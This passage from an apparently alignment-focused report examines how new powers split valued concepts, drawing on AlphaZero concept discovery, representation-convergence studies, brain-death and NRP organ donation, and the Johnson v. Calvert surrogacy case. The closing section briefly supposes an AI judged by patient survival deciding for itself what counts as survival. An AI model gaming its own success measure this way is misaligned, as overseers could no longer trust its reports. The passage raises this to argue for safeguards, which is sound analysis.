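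*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the trained network, although its training included no human games and did not reward humanlike play.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so they searched for directions along which activity was consistently higher, or consistently lower, in the continuation it preferred than in worse ones. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero play similar positions it had not seen, and if patterns from AlphaZero's games described the concept better than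 patterns from human games did.

In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a small pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square where a grandmaster would have put it straight away. The pawn's advance exposes the black king, so White can trade the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together and still have the better position.

Schut and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn such concepts. Each player solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

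| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is small, and they note that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, since eight gains and two losses among 13 concepts should give at least 0.3. The improvement is therefore less certain than they suggest, though it may well be real.

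The study supports the idea that an AI can have concepts that experts lack but can learn. It provides less evidence about concepts that nobody could learn, because Schut and colleagues kept only those that another network could learn. Even when a player did learn a concept, the researchers found it hard to say what its puzzles had in common.

The problem of translating values also doesn't arise in chess. AlphaZero and the grandmasters have the same board, pieces and definition of winning, so a new concept changes how to pursue the goal but not the goal itself. But a person who learns a new way to think about health may have to reconsider what she wants.

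### Do different models converge?

If all capable models arrived at the same representation of the world, and people shared it, an AI would be less likely to outgrow human concepts. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that neural networks' representations of the world become more alike as the networks improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, or a point in space. To compare two networks, researchers can give pictures to one and matching texts to the other, then check whether each picture and its text have the same neighbours.

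Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size inflates the scores in some of these comparisons. Some measures give wider networks a higher score even when the networks are unrelated. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best match between layers is also higher by chance. They measured this effect by shuffling the pairs many times, and then corrected for it. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the points disappeared. The same items still tended to be neighbours across networks, but the distances between them did not match.

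In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this compares two things at once, because the measures of overall arrangement depend on distances and the measure of shared neighbours does not. They joined all the points in each network into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks had in common. After the same correction, networks with greater capacity generally shared more links, so the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The agreement was much weaker when they also required the links to have similar lengths.

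Similarly, an underground railway map shows which stations are connected but not how far apart they are. But the requirement can be very strict. In the middle of the three highlighted settings, a 1% difference in length reduces the credit for a shared link to about 37%.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The original study used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and texts. In a sample that small, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog might be pictures of any other dogs. In a much larger sample, they might be pictures of dogs of the same breed in the same pose, which is a harder test. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement falls sharply as the sample grows, unless researchers count proportionally more neighbours. They also found that agreement no longer increases with the strength of recent language models.

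Shared neighbours would help an AI find roughly what a person means by "tree". But the gardener's values may depend on how sick a tree is, and on exactly where the line between sick and healthy falls. The networks are less similar in their distances and in such fine distinctions. The comparisons also use existing pictures, videos and texts, so they provide little evidence about situations that only a more powerful AI could bring about.

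These studies compare networks with other networks, not with people. According to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if networks are converging on an accurate representation of reality that human brains share, larger and more capable networks should also match brain activity more closely. Agreement between networks can't replace a comparison with brain activity, because two networks trained on similar data could come to resemble each other without resembling a person.

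## Historical cases in which new powers split a valued category

People have gained powers that separated things one of their concepts had grouped together. Medical techniques did this with death and motherhood. The doctors, lawyers and judges who had to respond were not discussing AI, so the comparison with AI is this report's own analogy. In each case we can ask whether the old category already settled the answer, what people appealed to if it did not, and whether they later agreed.

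### Heartbeats without brain function

For most of history, someone whose heart and breathing stopped lost all brain function within minutes. Beecher, Adams, Barger and colleagues (1968) explained in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* that the absence of a heartbeat was therefore an accurate enough test of death. Mechanical ventilators and other life support changed this by letting doctors keep a patient's heart beating when the brain had no chance of recovering.

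Courts still applied the old test. In a 1958 Arkansas case, a car crash killed a man at once and left his wife in a coma until she died 17 days later. A petitioner argued that the couple had died together because both had lost the power to will at the same instant. The court refused to consider medical evidence for this argument because a person who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead. The old category still gave a definite answer, but some people no longer accepted it.

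Beecher and his colleagues, a committee of 13 at Harvard Medical School, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient must not respond even to intense pain, must not move or breathe unaided, and must have no reflexes. To test breathing, doctors would turn off the ventilator for three minutes. A flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors would rule out very low body temperature and sedative drugs, and repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. They would then declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator, so as not to turn it off on someone still legally alive.

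Beecher's committee wanted a new definition because patients in this state were a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds, and because the old criteria caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Neither reason shows that a patient with a beating heart is dead. The committee also argued that an organ with no possibility of working again is dead for all practical purposes, but this shows only that the patient's brain is dead. To conclude that the patient is dead, we also have to accept that the brain is what matters, and the old category had never required anyone to decide that.

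People agreed on the tests for death before they agreed on what death is. Time magazine reported that an international medical assembly, which met in Sydney when the Harvard proposal appeared, could not agree on a precise definition of death. Its guidelines were still remarkably similar to Harvard's.

American legal and medical bodies later wrote a model law for the states to adopt, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980), which took its final form in 1981. Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible cessation of either

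1. circulatory and respiratory functions, or
2. all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem.

The commissioners explained that the first part restates the traditional rule and would still cover the great majority of deaths. The second part is for patients whose artificial support makes the first test unusable. Pope reports in *Brain Death Statutes* that 40 of 56 US jurisdictions have adopted the Act and the other 16 have substantially similar rules. But De Georgia finds in *History of brain death as death* that many of the controversies about brain death remain unsettled.

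### "Cannot" and "will not"

The word "irreversible" also turned out to combine two ideas. Some patients with catastrophic brain injuries keep a little brain function, so they are not brain dead. If the family agrees to withdraw life support, the heart usually stops. Medscape's *Does New Heart Transplant Method Challenge Definition of Death?* reports that doctors then normally wait five minutes, declare death, and let surgeons remove the organs. By December 2025, about half of all US donors had died this way, according to AOPO, the association of US organ procurement organisations.

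Five minutes after circulation stops, a medical team might still be able to restart the heart. *Ethical Issues in Uncontrolled Donation After Circulatory Determination of Death*, a review of the literature, therefore distinguishes an irreversible loss of circulation, which nobody can reverse, from a permanent one, which will not reverse by itself and which nobody will reverse. Doctors declare death once the loss is permanent, and it soon becomes irreversible because nobody attempts resuscitation.

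When nobody knew how to restart a heart, this distinction made no practical difference. Now what "cannot" happen depends on the skills and equipment available, while what "will not" happen depends on what people decide. Two patients could be in the same physical condition five minutes after their hearts stopped, one with doctors who have agreed not to resuscitate and the other with doctors on their way with a defibrillator. If death requires only permanence, the first patient is dead and the second may not be. In Price's terms, restarting the heart is an option for the doctors, so until they have decided not to restart it, they can't treat it as settled that the heart will stay stopped.

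Heart transplants make the problem more obvious. Bhatia and Tibballs (2022) argue that if a donor's heart works in a recipient, the donor's circulation had never ceased irreversibly. Strictly, this shows only that the heart could beat again in the recipient, but it presumably could have done so in the donor too. They suggest redefining death in law as the irreversible loss of brain function after circulation has ceased, with medical proof that the brain's cortex has stopped working. They don't conclude that surgeons should stop performing these transplants.

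### Restarting circulation in donors

Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) restarts circulation in the donor's own body. Minutes after doctors declare death, surgeons connect a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs to keep them from deteriorating. They also aim to keep blood out of the brain. In the abdominal form, they first block the aorta near the diaphragm. In the form that includes the chest, where the heart may beat again, they block the arteries that lead from the aorta towards the head and arms.

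Whether the donor counts as dead then depends on which function must have ceased and on whether "irreversible" means that the function "cannot resume" or "will not resume". The table applies each reading to a donor whose heart stopped five minutes earlier. In the table, "circulation" means blood flow anywhere in the body.

| Requirement for death | Donation without NRP | Donation with NRP |
|---|---|---|
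| Nobody can restore circulation | doubtful | not met |
| Nobody will restore circulation | met | not met |
| Nobody can restore brain function | doubtful | doubtful |
| Nobody will restore brain function | met | met if no blood reaches the brain |

Without NRP, doctors could rely on permanence and leave open whether circulation or the brain mattered. With NRP, they have to choose, because only the view that the brain matters clearly allows the procedure.

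The American College of Physicians objected to NRP in a 2021 statement, which Deseret News (2024) quotes in *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate*. The College argued that if circulation returns, the earlier finding of irreversibility was "apparently inaccurate", and that the donor becomes brain dead only because of what the surgeons do. In Relias Media's *Ethical Controversy Persists Over Organ Procurement Method*, the heart surgeon Nader Moazami replies that NRP respects both the legal definition of death and the dead donor rule, which forbids surgeons from taking vital organs from a living patient.

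A European consensus conference in Bucharest chose the last reading. According to *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, a patient who has gone five minutes without circulation is dead if nobody will try to restore blood flow to the brain, regardless of what happens to the rest of the body. *cDCDD and Heart Procurement*, written from the perspective of French critical care, describes a broad international consensus that death is the permanent loss of brain function. American law still uses the word "irreversible", and the Uniform Law Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023), a draft revision, contained alternative versions of the definition.

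Keeping blood out of the brain has also proved harder than surgeons expected. In November 2025 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, issued *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols*, which warned of verified but extremely rare cases in which blood had reached the brain. This can happen if a clamp fails or a donor has unusual blood vessels. The transplant surgeon Claire Morgan told NPR, for *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), that teams had seen signs of life in such cases. If she is right, those donors had not lost brain function irreversibly, and the loss would have been permanent only if surgeons had kept blood from reaching the brain.

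The OPTN's 2026 *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* recommended that surgeons cut the blocked vessels as well as close them, so that any leaking blood drains away before it reaches the brain. It also recommended that they avoid paralysing drugs, which could hide movement, and return the donor to the original medical team at any sign of life. On 6 November 2026, the OPTN's board approved the first national policy on NRP, effective 6 December.

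Critics told NPR that the policy doesn't address the main question. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross said that NRP takes organs "from people who are no longer dead", and Matthew DeCamp, also a bioethicist, called the policy "the cart before the horse". Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency that oversees the system, answered that NRP is ethical, and safe if surgeons do it properly. The passage on the definition of death in the OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community* discusses only keeping blood from the brain. That is a good answer for people who already define death by the brain, but Ross's objection is about circulation.

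Hospitals also disagree. *Organ Procurement Organization Perspectives on Normothermic Regional Perfusion Practices* summarises interviews in which staff at organ procurement organisations described some hospitals that allow only the abdominal form and others that are uncomfortable with both forms. Nearly sixty years after the Harvard report, doctors, lawyers and ethicists agree about most deaths, but they still disagree when a new technique means that a patient can meet one criterion for death without meeting another.

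### Two women with proof of motherhood

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in the late 1970s. Before then, the woman who gave birth to a child had also provided the egg. Once doctors could transfer an embryo to someone else, one woman could provide the egg and another could give birth.

Crispina Calvert could not carry a child after a hysterectomy, but her ovaries still produced eggs. In January 1990 she and her husband Mark signed a contract with Anna Johnson. Johnson agreed to carry an embryo made from the Calverts' egg and sperm and to give up any parental rights, and the Calverts agreed to pay her $10,000. Relations broke down during the pregnancy, both sides went to court, and Johnson gave birth to a boy in September. In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the Supreme Court of California had to decide which woman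 was the boy's "natural mother", meaning the one who was legally his mother without adopting him.

California's parentage law dated from 1975, when surrogacy disputes were virtually unknown. It let a woman prove that she was a child's mother by showing that she had given birth, and the court held that genetic evidence from a blood test was also enough. Johnson had given birth to the child and Calvert had the genetic evidence, so both women qualified, but California recognised only one natural mother for each child. The same kind of "either … or" rule had worked for death because a patient can meet both conditions without contradiction.

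Older law was no clearer. The court discussed a Latin maxim that gestation demonstrates who the mother is. This could mean that carrying a child makes a woman its mother, or that it is conclusive evidence of a genetic tie, which is what really makes her the mother. Nobody had to choose between these meanings until a woman could carry a child who was not genetically hers, just as nobody has to distinguish the thermometer reading from the warmth until the two differ.

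Both sides nevertheless claimed that the old category settled the case. Johnson's lawyer argued that it "tortures the English language" to call a woman who was never pregnant a mother, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Cool to O.C. Surrogate Mother's Case*. The lower appeal court had thought existing law led to "one inevitable destination", a ruling for the Calverts, according to the newspaper's *Appellate Court Rules Against O.C. Surrogate*. It had read the statute as requiring a genetic tie before proof of birth could count. The Supreme Court of California rejected this reading and found no clear preference for either kind of proof.

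The majority held that when the genetic mother and the birth mother are different women, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth of a child and raise it as her own. It argued that the child in this case would not have existed without the Calverts' decision to have him. It also thought that the interests of people who plan to have a child usually match the child's, and that the rule would give a child certainty if neither woman wanted custody.

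Justice Kennard, who dissented, replied that the child would not have existed without Johnson either. A causal model makes her point clear. Let E be 1 if Calvert provides the egg, C be 1 if Johnson carries the child, and B be 1 if the child is born. Then

B = E × C

Both do(E = 0) and do(C = 0) give B = 0. Nobody in the case disputed this model, so a better understanding of the causes would not have settled which woman was the mother. Anchoring could therefore preserve the causal structure of a person's concept perfectly without showing the AI how to apply the concept after a split.

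Kennard also objected that giving credit to whoever first had the idea of the child treated children like intellectual property. She would have asked which outcome was best for the child. The majority answered that this test confuses parentage with custody and would leave a child's position unstable during a lawsuit.

The majority's rule gives opposite results for the same biological arrangement. A woman who carries a child from a donated egg and intends to raise it is the natural mother, and the donor is not. As with permanence, the answer depends partly on what people have decided to do, and not only on genes or pregnancy.

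The court could also have divided the category of motherhood. Kennard distinguished genetic, gestational and social motherhood, and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to find that the child had two mothers. The majority declined because giving Johnson rights would diminish Calvert's role in a stable family. Three terms might describe the situation better than one, but the court would still have to decide who should bring up the child.

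Six of the seven justices agreed that Calvert was the natural mother, though one of the six thought the court should have left the wider question of surrogacy contracts to the legislature. The law professor Martha Field told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the ruling put a contract above family law. Under a model law from 1988, by contrast, the woman who gave birth would be the mother unless a court had approved the surrogacy before conception. In 1994 a California appeal court, in a passage quoted by Alexi, a legal research company, still described the two women's claims under the 1975 law as equal and in need of a tie-breaker. Judges in California thus agreed on where the old law did not settle the question and had a rule for those cases, but a binding ruling does not necessarily persuade the people who objected to it.

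### An AI in the doctors' position

An AI designed in 1950 to keep patients alive, and anchored to what people then meant by death, might have kept hearts beating for years in patients whose brains could never recover. The fixed anchor would have given a definite answer that many people later rejected. For motherhood, a fixed anchor might have given no answer.

When the old categories failed, people appealed to the purposes of those categories. They asked who needed the hospital beds and organs, who would care for the child, and what everyone had planned. An AI would therefore need to know why a person cares about a category as well as how she recognises it. Even then, her reasons might conflict, as Kennard's did with the majority's.

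The Harvard committee also recognised that whoever applies a category may benefit from the result. It recommended that doctors who declare a death take no part in any later transplant from that patient. Similarly, if a hospital judges an AI by how many of its patients survive, the AI should not decide what counts as survival.

DeCamp's complaint about the order of events suggests that, as another safeguard, an AI could wait until people have decided how a category applies before using a power that splits it. Doctors were already performing NRP when the first national policy came out. Waiting can do harm, though. About 12 Americans die every day because of the organ shortage, according to NPR, and an AI that waited for agreement about death might wait for decades.

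Two cases can't show how often new powers split a valued category. These two are well known because they caused disputes, and many other new techniques may have changed nothing that anyone cared about. The changes were also slow, with twelve years between the Harvard report and the model law on death, and more than ten between the first birth from in vitro fertilisation and the ruling in California. An AI could introduce many such changes in a year, leaving courts and committees little time to consider each one.

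Every dispute also had humans on both sides. The surgeons had bodies like their patients' and the judges had mothers, so they could understand what was at stake without having to find "death" or "mother" in an unfamiliar ontology. The cases are evidence about how people apply a value after a split, but not about whether an AI with a different model would notice that it was about to cause one.
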